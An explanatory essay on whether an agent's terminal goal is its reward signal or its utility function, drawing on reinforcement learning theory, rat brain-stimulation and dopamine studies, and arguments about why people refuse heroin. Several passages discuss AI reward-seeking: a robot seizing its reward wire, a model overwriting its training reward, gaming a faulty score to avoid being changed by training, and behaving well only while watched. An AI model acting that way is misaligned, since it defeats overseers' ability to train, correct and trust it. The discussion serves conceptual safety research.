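# Is an Agent's Terminal Goal Its Reward or Its Utility Function?

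## What reward, utility and terminal goals are

Reinforcement learning trains machines by scoring what they do instead of showing them the right action. After each action the machine tries, the designers send it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Psychologists use "reward" for food, juice or anything else that an animal will work for, and neuroscientists use it for the brain activity that such things set off.

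Suppose engineers train a robot in this way to clear trash from the floors of an office building. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it puts in the bin, and after some weeks it clears the whole building every night. Does it want clear floors, or does it want the reward? Nobody can tell by watching it work as long as it gets the reward only by clearing the floors. The answer starts to matter when the robot can get the reward some other way, for example because it has found the wire that carries the reward. A robot that wants the reward then has reason to seize the wire and leave the trash on the floor, which researchers call *wireheading*. Philosophers have long argued about whether people want things or only the satisfaction of getting them, and some of the current debate about machines repeats that argument.

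### Reward and utility

The *reward signal* is the number the robot receives, or the corresponding brain event in an animal, and it changes how the learner will act later. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the number, which here is 1 for a piece of trash in the bin and 0 for anything else. If a jammed sensor registers trash in an empty bin, the signal no longer follows the engineers' rule, even though the rule has not changed.

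Most algorithms aim at more than the next number. They maximize a sum of future rewards, the *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. A *value function* is a learned estimate of this sum. An empty corridor gives the robot no reward, but it has a high value if it leads to a cafeteria where people drop litter all day. The *policy* is the rule that picks the robot's actions. In modern systems it is often a neural network, and it may or may not use a value function.

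A *utility function*, a concept from economics and decision theory, assigns numbers to outcomes in order to rank them. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of someone deciding whether to give a sick sister penicillin. The outcome in which she lives has a utility of 1, and the outcome in which she dies has a utility of 0. Her chance of living is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 0.9 for penicillin and 0.3 for doing nothing, so the decider chooses penicillin. The decider uses the utilities to rate imagined outcomes and never receives them, whereas a reward signal arrives after the act and changes the learner.

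In this example, saving the sister is a *terminal goal*, something the agent pursues for its own sake, and giving penicillin is an *instrumental goal*, a means to that end. The two respond differently to a change of belief. Someone who learned that penicillin would kill the sister would no longer want to inject it, but would want to save her as much as before. The distinction is not always sharp. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would save a sister if doing so created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Saving her is still a terminal goal in that case, but the Earth matters too, and a utility function over whole outcomes can include both.

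### Habit and planning

In *model-free* learning, a system stores a number for how well each action has worked. The robot turns left at the elevators because doing so has earned it plenty of reward, and it doesn't represent what lies beyond them. If human cleaners take over the cafeteria, the robot has to make the useless trip, perhaps many times, before that number falls. In *model-based* learning, the system also learns what leads to what, and it chooses actions by predicting where they lead. Once its model includes the fact that the cafeteria is clean, the robot can change its route without making a wasted trip.

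Animals act both on the outcomes they expect and out of habit. In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, no longer delivering pellets, the injected rats pressed it less from the start, even though they had never felt sick after pressing it. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets are bad. A year later, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Pairing the pellets with nausea sharply reduced pressing in the 100-press group but hardly affected the 500-press group.

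A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it has learned to avoid is acting out of habit. It is not pursuing the food in any useful sense, and there is no sign that it is pursuing reward either. So there may be no good answer to what a purely model-free system finally wants. A planner, however, has to score the futures it imagines, and it could score them by how clean the floor is or by how much reward it will receive. Seth Herd, answering the question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, notes that a well-known argument against reward as a goal addressed model-free methods, while humans use model-based learning at least some of the time. Herd expects the AI systems most worth worrying about to pursue reward even more than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it.

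### Three claims behind one slogan

"Agents want reward" can stand for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the others.

The most general claim about goals and reward is the *reward hypothesis*, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces to Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can usefully be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues formalize a goal as a ranking of possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. They show that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, some reward function with some discount ranks policies in the same order. The hypothesis can therefore be settled by a proof, or by a counterexample in the form of a goal that no reward function can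 express, but not by an experiment on a robot. It also fits both of the robots in dispute, the one that wants clear floors and the one that wants the signal, because we can write a reward function that rewards what each one wants.

Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the agent's preferences from its designer's, which many discussions fail to do. A designer may be able to express a purpose perfectly as reward and still end up with an agent that has different preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

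Another claim is that an agent that learns from reward will come to value the signal itself. This is a prediction about training that could be true of one system and false of another, and it is usually stated in too little detail. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes several things that a *reward-seeker* might want. It might want the total reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score. A similar system would want only the return that follows a single action. The number in the log also differs from the number that the training algorithm uses. A system that wanted the second would overwrite it given the chance, even if the log still showed a failure.

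Good performance in training is weak evidence of what an AI's terminal goal is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) sets out three rival forecasts: that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward only "chisels" context-dependent habits of thought into them, and that they will end up with some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these would produce behavior that training favors. Redwood Research therefore discusses "honest tests", in which developers give a model real control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum, though the model may not believe that the control is real. Exploiting a faulty score in ordinary training doesn't show that a model cares about the score either, since a model with quite different goals might do the same to avoid being changed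 by training.

The last claim is that an agent's goal is whatever utility function describes its choices. The closest view in philosophy is the action-based theory of desire, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This is the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). The theory mentions belief because otherwise a person who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. Even with belief included, there are awkward cases, such as the tennis player who, out of nerves, serves in a way he believes will be a fault.

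Matuschak, in notes on *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, reports Sutton's similar proposal that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behavior. If so, a utility function fitted to the system's choices last month should predict its choices next month better than a list of its habits would. Fitting the past choices alone is weak evidence of a goal, because some utility function can be found to fit any behavior.

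People slide between these claims without noticing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a philosopher who maintains that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is well. When asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice most. This answer switches from the pleasure she expects to the expected utility of her choice. Any choice an ideal decider makes has the highest expected utility for that decider, so the answer leaves open which outcomes she gave high utility to. She has to *imagine* her son alive in order to save him, but she is steering toward the living son, not her own act of imagining. The example shows that a mind can care about something outside itself, but not that every mother does.

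### The separating choice

During training, the trash robot always got a clear floor and the reward signal together. To find out which one is its terminal goal, one would have to make it choose between a clear floor without the signal and a littered floor with it.

| | Reward signal | No reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor clear | Ordinary success, welcome to either kind of robot | A robot that wants clear floors picks this over a littered floor with the signal |
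| Floor littered | A robot that wants the signal picks this over a clear floor without it | Ordinary failure, of no use to either kind of robot |

In normal training, a robot gets both a clear floor and the signal when it succeeds, and neither when it fails, so we can't tell which of the two kinds of robot it is. To find out, we can offer it a *separating choice* between a clear floor without the signal and the signal without a clear floor.

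The offer is hard to make fairly because the robot has to understand both options before it chooses. If a robot that runs on habit has never touched the wire, it will roll past it, which shows only that it lacks experience with the wire. Timing also matters. If the robot touches the wire by accident and gets a burst of reward, the learning algorithm will immediately make it more likely to touch the wire again. By the tenth visit, the robot's behavior reflects the effects of nine bursts, so its first informed choice is better evidence of what it wanted beforehand.

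Later consequences can also make the test unreliable. A robot that wants clear floors might take the signal once if it expects a low score to make the engineers retrain it, and a robot that wants the signal might clean diligently while they watch. Picking the clear floor also rules out, at most, the signal as the robot's goal. The robot might instead want trash to go into the bin, in which case it might tip the bin out and start again.

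The robot may also want both cleared rooms and signal. Suppose its utility is *a* for each cleared room plus *b* for each unit of signal. If it chooses one cleared room over one unit of signal, that shows only that *a* is larger than *b*. If it then gives up the room for five units, *b* is more than a fifth of *a*. A series of such offers measures how much the robot values the signal, which is more useful than knowing only whether it does.

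The robot's choice can count against only one of the three claims, the prediction that trained agents come to value the signal. It does so if the robot knowingly gives up the signal for a clear floor. The reward hypothesis is compatible with either choice, and someone who identifies goals with fitted utility functions can wait for the robot to choose and then write down a function that matches.

### Target states and success metrics

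Part of the disagreement may come from using "goal" to mean two different things. A *target state* is a condition of the world that an agent's actions aim to bring about. A *success metric* is the quantity the agent uses to measure how good a state is. When a person eats an ice cream, eating it is the target state, and the value conveyed by the brain's reward signal is the success metric. For the trash robot, the target state might be a clear floor, while the success metric is the output of the reward function. People who deny that agents pursue reward could then be right about target states, and their opponents could be right about success metrics.

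This differs from the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals, which are both target states within a plan. The robot may aim at clear floors for their own sake even if it learned to do so only because reward followed them, since the way a goal came about does not make it a means to something else.

The best argument for calling a success metric a goal comes from agents that keep learning while they act. Each night the robot can clean the cafeteria, where it is sure to find litter, or explore a new wing that may hold more. Weighing a sure gain against information seems to require a common measure, and expected reward is the obvious candidate. Many neuroscientists think that animal brains compute a "common currency" of value for such trade-offs, though the idea has critics. The argument is fairly convincing about what guides learning but less convincing about what the robot aims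 at, because a crude rule such as "explore one night in ten" also trades known gains for information without aiming at reward. Once training ends, the engineers can also switch off the reward function, and the robot will keep clearing floors.

The forum commenter paul dfr distinguishes two readings of the reward signal. On the "constitutive" reading, which paul dfr takes to be the textbook one, the agent optimizes the signal itself. On the "evidential" reading, the signal is more like a sense impression, which gives the agent evidence about a hidden quantity it cares about. Standard algorithms are then the special case in which this evidence is always accurate and the agent knows it. An agent that allowed for error in the signal would have little to gain from tampering with it, because that would only make its evidence less reliable. paul dfr also expects such an agent to hesitate before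 doing anything irreversible, in case its estimate of what is valuable is wrong.

Some agents may pursue a goal without having a metric that scores outcomes against it. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) describes architects who work toward an ideal cathedral they have in mind, though they might find it very hard to score how far any actual cathedral falls short. Similarly, a rocket fixed on a target does not calculate how bad it would be to miss to the left. If some agents work this way, a utility function fitted to their choices may predict those choices well without corresponding to anything inside the agents.

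One philosophical theory of desire distinguishes what makes a mental state a desire from what the desire is for. Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The connection to reward makes the state a desire, but a desire for tea is still for tea rather than for reward. One odd consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that a creature that could neither move nor feel would have desires so long as it represented things and learned in the right way. Whether the trash robot desires anything, and what it desires, would depend on what sets off its learning. If the robot's own representation of a clear floor does, it desires clear floors. If a sensor in the bin sends the reward and the robot represents nothing in the process, it is doubtful that the robot desires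 anything.

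## Rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was testing a rat with a wire in its brain. When Olds pressed a hand-held button, the rat got a quarter-second shock. It kept going back to the part of the enclosure where it had last been shocked, according to *James Olds* (1999), a National Academy of Sciences biographical memoir.

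In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats control the current. Each rat had a large lever in its box, and a press sent a brief pulse to its brain and did nothing else. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats with wires in the septal area, a region in the middle of the forebrain, pressed about as often as rats do for natural rewards. Olds and Milner also ran control periods with the current off. Bourgeois, in *A Report on the Techniques Developed for Chronic Implantation of Electrodes*, summarizes the result: the rats pressed at a high rate only when pressing brought septal stimulation. This comparison shows that the current kept the rats pressing, but not whether they were seeking it or it only made them restless.

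### What the rats gave up and put up with

Olds (1958) reports fuller measurements in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Each press on the pedal delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Rats sometimes stepped on the pedal by accident, because it sat where they stood to look out of the box. With no current, they pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With current at a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times an hour from the start. In one early experiment, Olds tested 76 sites across the brain. Rats returned for more current at 36 of them, avoided the pedal at 11, and showed neither reaction at the other 29.

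| Site of the wire | Presses an hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, in front of the hypothalamus | about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

Olds inferred that the rate of self-stimulation at a site probably depends on how many "reward" cells surround the tip of the wire, so a higher rate need not mean a stronger desire.

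Olds at first suspected that rats pressed the pedal compulsively because they were shut in a small box with it. To check, he had hungry rats run a maze, some for food and some for brain stimulation. By the end, the stimulation group ran as fast as the food group. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current, took more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. Restlessness left over from the last stimulation can't explain this improvement, since that stimulation was a day earlier. The rats had learned where the pedal was and hurried to it.

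Another test measured how much pain rats would endure for stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for a day endured for food. In a 1956 article quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds also described hungry rats that stopped for stimulation on their way to food and never went on to eat. This comes close to a separating choice, although these rats had already felt the current.

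The science fiction writer Larry Niven drew on such experiments in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, which introduced the word *wirehead* for someone with a wire to the brain's pleasure center. In Niven's stories, the laboratory rats ignore food and press the lever until they die. But the rat whose record Olds printed pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Some rats did seem to get enough. One with a wire in the septal area pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all day. AI researchers later applied Niven's word to machines. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the rat's lever with an imaginary box that lets a reward-maximizing program alter its own observations.

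Olds concluded from later experiments that the brain has something like a food-reward system and a separate sex-reward system. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. At others, castrated rats pressed more after injections of testosterone. In 16 animals the two effects ran in opposite directions, so that where hunger raised the rate, testosterone tended to lower it. These results don't fit well with the idea that the wire taps a single reward signal that food, water and sex all normally set off. A hungry rat that presses for current at a "food" site may be after something closer to food than to reward in general.

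### What the patients reported

Unlike rats, patients can describe what the current feels like. The psychiatrist Robert Heath recorded what two patients said about stimulating their own brains, and concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will press at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". If so, we can't infer from a rat's 5,000 presses an hour that it is enjoying itself.

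The best-known later case is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues report in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986) that the current gave her erotic sensations and she came to use it compulsively. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, according to a passage from the case report in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She also had attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity.

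She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. A person who cared only about the stimulation would have had no reason to ask for limits. Even if she only wanted relief from the anxiety, that would be a goal other than the stimulation. She therefore seems to have kept some of her earlier concerns while the stimulation controlled most of what she did.

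This is a single case, and it's hard to tell which event in her brain she was seeking. Portenoy and colleagues also report brain scans showing that stimulation on one side raised glucose use in both hemispheres, so the current was doing much more than activating a pleasure center.

### Pleasure, wanting or a teaching signal

The word "reward" can refer to at least three things in the brain: pleasure, the urge to pursue something, or a signal that changes what the animal will do next time. Food normally produces all three at once, but stimulating the brain with an electrode may not.

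One of Olds's results already counts against the idea that the current simply gave rats pleasure. At a forebrain site where a rat would stimulate itself more than 1,000 times an hour, the current also made it eat almost 50% more. If the current felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, the rat should have eaten less. Olds offered other explanations, such as the current reaching neighboring hunger and reward areas. But we would also expect this result if the current made the rat want things more.

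The case for a teaching signal rests mostly on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release in many other parts of the brain. On the standard account, bursts of dopamine report a *reward prediction error*, which is the reward received minus the reward expected:

δ = r − V

Here r is the reward, V is the animal's current estimate of it, and δ is the error. After each trial, the animal moves its estimate by a fraction of the error. Suppose a tone comes before a drop of juice worth 10, the animal expects nothing at first, and the fraction is one half. On the third trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

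| Trial | Expected (V) | Received (r) | Error (δ) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

On the second trial, the same drop of juice produces a smaller error because the animal partly expected it. The missing drop on the third trial produces a negative error, which lowers the estimate. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that the signal can thus raise or lower the value an animal attaches to a cue. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews evidence for how this change happens. Unexpected reward releases dopamine in the striatum, a region that helps select actions, and the dopamine strengthens connections that were active just before. What the animal had just sensed and done then has more influence on its next choice.

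If this account is right, the dopamine burst is the difference between what engineers call the reward signal, which is the 10 in the example, and the reward the animal expected. The burst is therefore not the reward signal itself. An animal whose goal was the burst would prefer juice that came as a surprise to juice it could count on, and it would benefit from forgetting what the tone meant.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, argue that dopamine supplies *incentive salience*, the quality that makes a cue or a reward attractive and hard to ignore. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire, and they call the pleasure of a reward "liking". *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviewed the evidence, including a new study of what rats can still do after losing their dopamine, and concluded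 that dopamine neither produces this pleasure nor drives learning about rewards.

Researchers measure "liking" in rats by their reactions to tastes, and "wanting" by whether they approach a reward and how much effort they make to get it. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while a rat that tastes something nasty gapes and shakes its head. The forum writer Yvain, in *Are wireheads happy?*, describes a Michigan study that knocked out one system at a time. Without "liking", rats ate just as much of a favorite food but no longer licked their lips. Without "wanting", they seemed to enjoy the food as much but made little effort to find it. Yvain concludes that someone who paid for a wire in the brain might end up unhappy and desperate to keep the current on. The woman with the thalamic electrode only partly fits this description, because she reported erotic sensations.

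The distinction between wanting and liking applies to utility as well as reward. Berridge and Aldridge treat "wanting" as a form of *decision utility*, the weight an option has in a choice, which can differ from *experienced utility*, how good the outcome feels. Yvain's post argued that if wanting and liking differ, much of economics and utilitarian philosophy is in trouble. A commenter objected that the utility in a utility function only represents an agent's preferences, while the utility that utilitarians want to maximize is pleasure or goodness, and Yvain conceded the point. A utility function fitted to the choices of a rat at the lever would assign a very high value to the current, whether or not the rat enjoyed it.

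### The rats that were drawn to a nasty taste

Berridge's group also showed that "wanting" can conflict with everything an animal has learned about how good something is. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always appeared just before water about three times as salty as the sea was squirted into the rat's mouth. Another came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

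After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these animals had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though the salt water had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable.

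A model-free learner could not have done this, because its stored number for the salt lever would still have been negative. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant *salt*, and their brains must have given that memory a new value to suit the body's new need. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009). Leaving out rewards further in the future, it amounts to

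"wanting" = r + log κ

where r is now the learned value of the cue and κ stands for the state of the brain at that moment. In the state in which the rats trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −2 repels them. If the lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the same lever has a pull of +3. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The formula needs some help, though, because a general boost would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. κ has to depend on what the cue predicts, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain works that out.

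Robinson and Berridge's result is weaker evidence that "wanting" separates from "liking". More than 80% of the rats also showed "liking" reactions to the salt lever in the new state, before they had tasted the salt again. When they did taste the salty water, most of their reactions were positive. So "wanting" and "liking" changed together, and neither matched the rats' past experience. Someone who thinks that animals pursue pleasure can still say that these rats expected to enjoy the salt. It is harder to argue that they were pursuing a reward the lever had brought them before, since it had never brought them one.

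In earlier, related experiments, however, rats newly short of salt did not return to actions that had once produced it until they had tasted salt again while short of it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that rats respond differently when there is a distinctive cue, such as a lever or a smell, that can itself become attractive. If they are right, an animal can be drawn to a cue for something before it has worked out that the thing is worth pursuing.

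### Dopamine that teaches without attracting

Some recent experiments raise the question of whether dopamine has to carry value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mice moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and it did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. This response shrank as the mice came to make the same movement reliably after the same sound, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. They call this signal an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action taken and how strongly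 the animal's habits predicted it.

They then used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum while the mice were choosing. Over a session, the mice came to favor the side paired with the stimulation. The light did not push them to that side on the same trial, so it seems to have worked by teaching them. Yet when the mice could trigger the same stimulation by going to a particular place, they neither sought it out nor avoided it. When they could choose freely between ports, releasing dopamine in the ventral striatum drew them to the stimulated port, but releasing it in the tail did not.

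This may be the most useful of the animal experiments for the question of goals, because it shows that a signal can train an animal without the animal wanting it. At Olds's lever, the training and the wanting happened together. But the signal in the tail isn't enough for learning on its own. In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because it repeated whatever it had done before. It needed reward to get started, but then it learned faster than a learner with only reward prediction errors. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their own mice, so its function is not settled.

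Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found, by contrast, that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as later errors in predicting reward. The rats had learned which neutral cue followed which before any of the cues had to do with reward. In one of the two regions, dopamine release also reflected value that the rats could only have inferred. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose instead that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from what it does.

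Some dopamine seems to signal value, but much of it signals other information, and its effect depends on where it is released. Anyone who claims that an animal's real goal is "its reward signal" has to specify which signal. If they mean whatever changes later behavior, the mice in the place test are a counterexample.

### Before the first shock

Olds's rats started looking for the current only after they had felt it. After a single shock at one of the best sites in the brain, a rat sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in its way until it stepped on the pedal again. Two or three presses later, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second.

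Two explanations fit this behavior equally well. The rat may have wanted the reward signal all along, and food was its only way of getting it until it found the pedal, which worked better. Or the rat may have wanted food, water and company, and the current gave it a new want. Experiments on rats can't decide between these explanations, because a rat can learn what the pedal does only by feeling the current, and the current may change what the rat wants. The experiments show that a signal can take over an animal's behavior once the animal has experienced it, but not what the animal wanted before that. People are better subjects for this question because they can learn what a drug or an electrode would do to them, and turn it down, without ever having tried it.

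## People who refuse heroin and the experience machine

Most adults know that heroin feels very good, and they could buy it in most large cities, yet few want to try it. Several writers on AI take this as evidence that people don't ultimately want reward.

### The argument from heroin

In July 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, gave participants in its summer program a day to write up their ideas. In one of the 28 resulting posts, collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, the writer asks why most people have no desire for heroin. The argument runs roughly as follows:

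1. Heroin sets off the brain's reward signal, and people can get hold of it.
2. Most people know this.
3. Most people do not want to try it.
4. Asked why, they say that addiction would keep them from achieving their goals, for example by leaving them broke and homeless.
5. Someone whose terminal goal was the reward signal would want heroin on learning what it does.
6. So the reward signal is not most people's terminal goal.

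The post leaves premise 5 unstated. According to the post, past pleasure and pain did make people what they are, but this history led them to pursue things very different from pleasure.

Hibbard had made a similar argument from introspection in 2013. Becoming a methamphetamine addict would change Hibbard's motives, so that health, marriage and friends would no longer matter. Hibbard judges the choice by present motives, and those things matter now, so becoming an addict looks like a bad choice. This explanation assumes that people know the drug changes its users, since otherwise they would not have this reason to refuse it. The 2018 post makes the same assumption and notes that we have seen what hard drugs do to other people.

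### Why an untried drug may have no pull

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, offers an explanation that needs less foresight. It builds on the model of the brain in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), and works like this:

1. A plan comes to mind, such as "maybe I'll take cocaine."
2. The brain scores the plan with a learned value function. The score depends on the concepts in the plan and on how much reward has come with those concepts before.
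3. The person carries out the plan if it scores higher than the alternatives.
4. If the reward that follows is higher or lower than the score predicted, the brain adjusts the score of whatever the person was thinking about at the time.

Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, expects that it would cause very intense feelings but finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral, because step 4 has never happened for cocaine. Reading papers about how cocaine acts on dopamine changes what Byrnes believes but hardly changes the score. This would explain why people become addicted to cocaine by taking it and not by reading about it.

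Byrnes compares the whole system to a woman with desires and a little demon that edits them whenever the reward differs from what she expected. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts her desire for whatever she happens to be thinking about. Over time, the two together tend toward more reward, but the woman makes the plans, and she pursues whatever the demon has made her desire so far. In this picture, someone can have a reward-maximizing learning process in their head without having reward as a goal.

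The demon could also make her desire the reward signal itself, since people can think about their own pleasure or their own brains. Byrnes gives two reasons why the signal might get little of the credit. Credit may go mainly to what comes just before the reward, and once something predicts the reward well, later predictors tend to get little credit. For example, a child learns early that candy brings reward, and years later she learns that candy does this by causing certain signals in her brain. Those signals predict the reward just as well, but her brain already predicts it from the candy, so there is no prediction error left to make the signals attractive.

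Byrnes therefore distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward and caring about nothing else. He thinks that nearly everyone has the weak drive, at least if wanting to feel good counts as wanting reward, and that almost no one has the strong one. The strong drive is easy to avoid, because the brain only has to give some credit to something other than reward once. But this is largely a result of how the strong drive is defined. Someone who would sacrifice almost anything for pleasure, but who cared slightly about a cat, would have only the weak drive, so the distinction doesn't measure how much people would give up for reward.

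Byrnes uses a second layer to reconcile this account with the rats in the previous section that were suddenly drawn to the salt lever. One part of the brain learns to predict what a plan will lead to, such as eating salt. A built-in part then scores that prediction according to what the body needs, so a lack of salt can raise the score at once. Presumably the body has no built-in need for cocaine that could do the same.

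First-time users are harder to explain. Everyone who has taken cocaine first decided to take it when, on Byrnes's account, it had no learned appeal of its own. Other ideas could have motivated them, such as fitting in with friends or satisfying curiosity. "Feeling good" is also an idea with a high score, and a friend's description can attach it to cocaine. Hearsay can then create some desire for the drug, so Byrnes has to claim that it usually creates much less than a dose would.

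### Two lessons from the same refusal

In a later exchange, a commenter drew a different conclusion from the fact that people refuse cocaine. Three statements were at issue, and they can't all be true:

- The human brain learns what to want from reward.
- Anything that learns in this way will want whatever gives it the most reward.
- Most people don't want cocaine.

The commenter and Byrnes both accepted that people don't want cocaine. The commenter concluded that learning from reward within a lifetime can't fully explain human motivation, and that evolution must have given us our concern for the real world. Byrnes concluded that a reward learner doesn't have to want cocaine.

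The commenter mainly worried that learning from reward seems too delicate a way to make anyone care about real things. A very simple learner might be content to watch a video of the thing it was trained to want, while a cleverer one would want the thing itself. An even cleverer one might realize that the thing matters only because of its effect on a reward circuit, and try to activate the circuit directly. Byrnes replied that the video would lose its appeal because no reward would follow it. But understanding the circuit wouldn't make activating it attractive, because the learner would still judge that plan with its existing value function, which no reward from the plan had yet changed.

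To illustrate how the appeal fades, Byrnes describes a woman who has always liked jazz and is now depressed. She puts some on, doesn't enjoy it, turns it off and probably won't try again. This shows how a value can fall when reward stops. But it also suggests that she was listening for the enjoyment, since the music hadn't changed. If hearing jazz had been her terminal goal, we might expect her to leave it on. Byrnes could answer that jazz *was* a terminal goal and that depression is now training her out of it. Her behavior fits both explanations.

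The commenter also pointed out that where any mistake is fatal, nobody survives to learn from one, so some of our caution must be inherited. Byrnes agreed that evolution matters but argued that it works partly through reward. People inherit a fear of heights, which makes standing at a cliff edge unpleasant, and they learn flexible ways to avoid cliffs. Both sides predict that people will refuse drugs, so drug refusal can't settle this disagreement.

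### Why someone who wanted reward might refuse too

Premise 5 of the heroin argument is the weak one. Someone who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime might refuse heroin because of what comes later, including withdrawal, poverty and an early death. Suppose a dose is worth 100 today and costs 10 on every later day, while a life without heroin is worth 0 each day. With the return defined in the first section, taking the dose is worth

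G = 100 − 10(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 100 − 10γ/(1 − γ)

With a discount rate γ of 0.9, this comes to 100 − 90 = 10, so the dose is worth taking. With γ at 0.95, it comes to 100 − 190 = −90, so it isn't. These numbers are invented. A patient reward maximizer and a person who cares about friends and work would both refuse, and both could truthfully say that addiction would ruin their plans. So the answers in premise 4 don't show which of the two someone is.

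Stigma is another possible reason for refusing, and it is also compatible with wanting reward, since Byrnes counts being liked and admired among the brain's built-in rewards. Another commenter described a captured revolutionary who seems to choose negative reward by letting himself be tortured to death instead of revealing a secret. Byrnes answered that pain counts against keeping the secret and the drive to be admired counts in favor, and that "the social rewards are real rewards too." The same answer covers someone who turns down heroin to keep her family's respect. But if any admirable motive can count as a reward, no refusal could show that people want something other than reward.

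Heroin is also a favorable example for the argument, because most people accept milder chemical rewards. *Wireheading*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists cigarettes and gambling alongside cocaine and heroin as existing ways to get pleasure or reward directly. Cigarettes and gambling have hundreds of millions of customers. People who refuse heroin but drink wine may be weighing the downsides of each, as a reward maximizer would.
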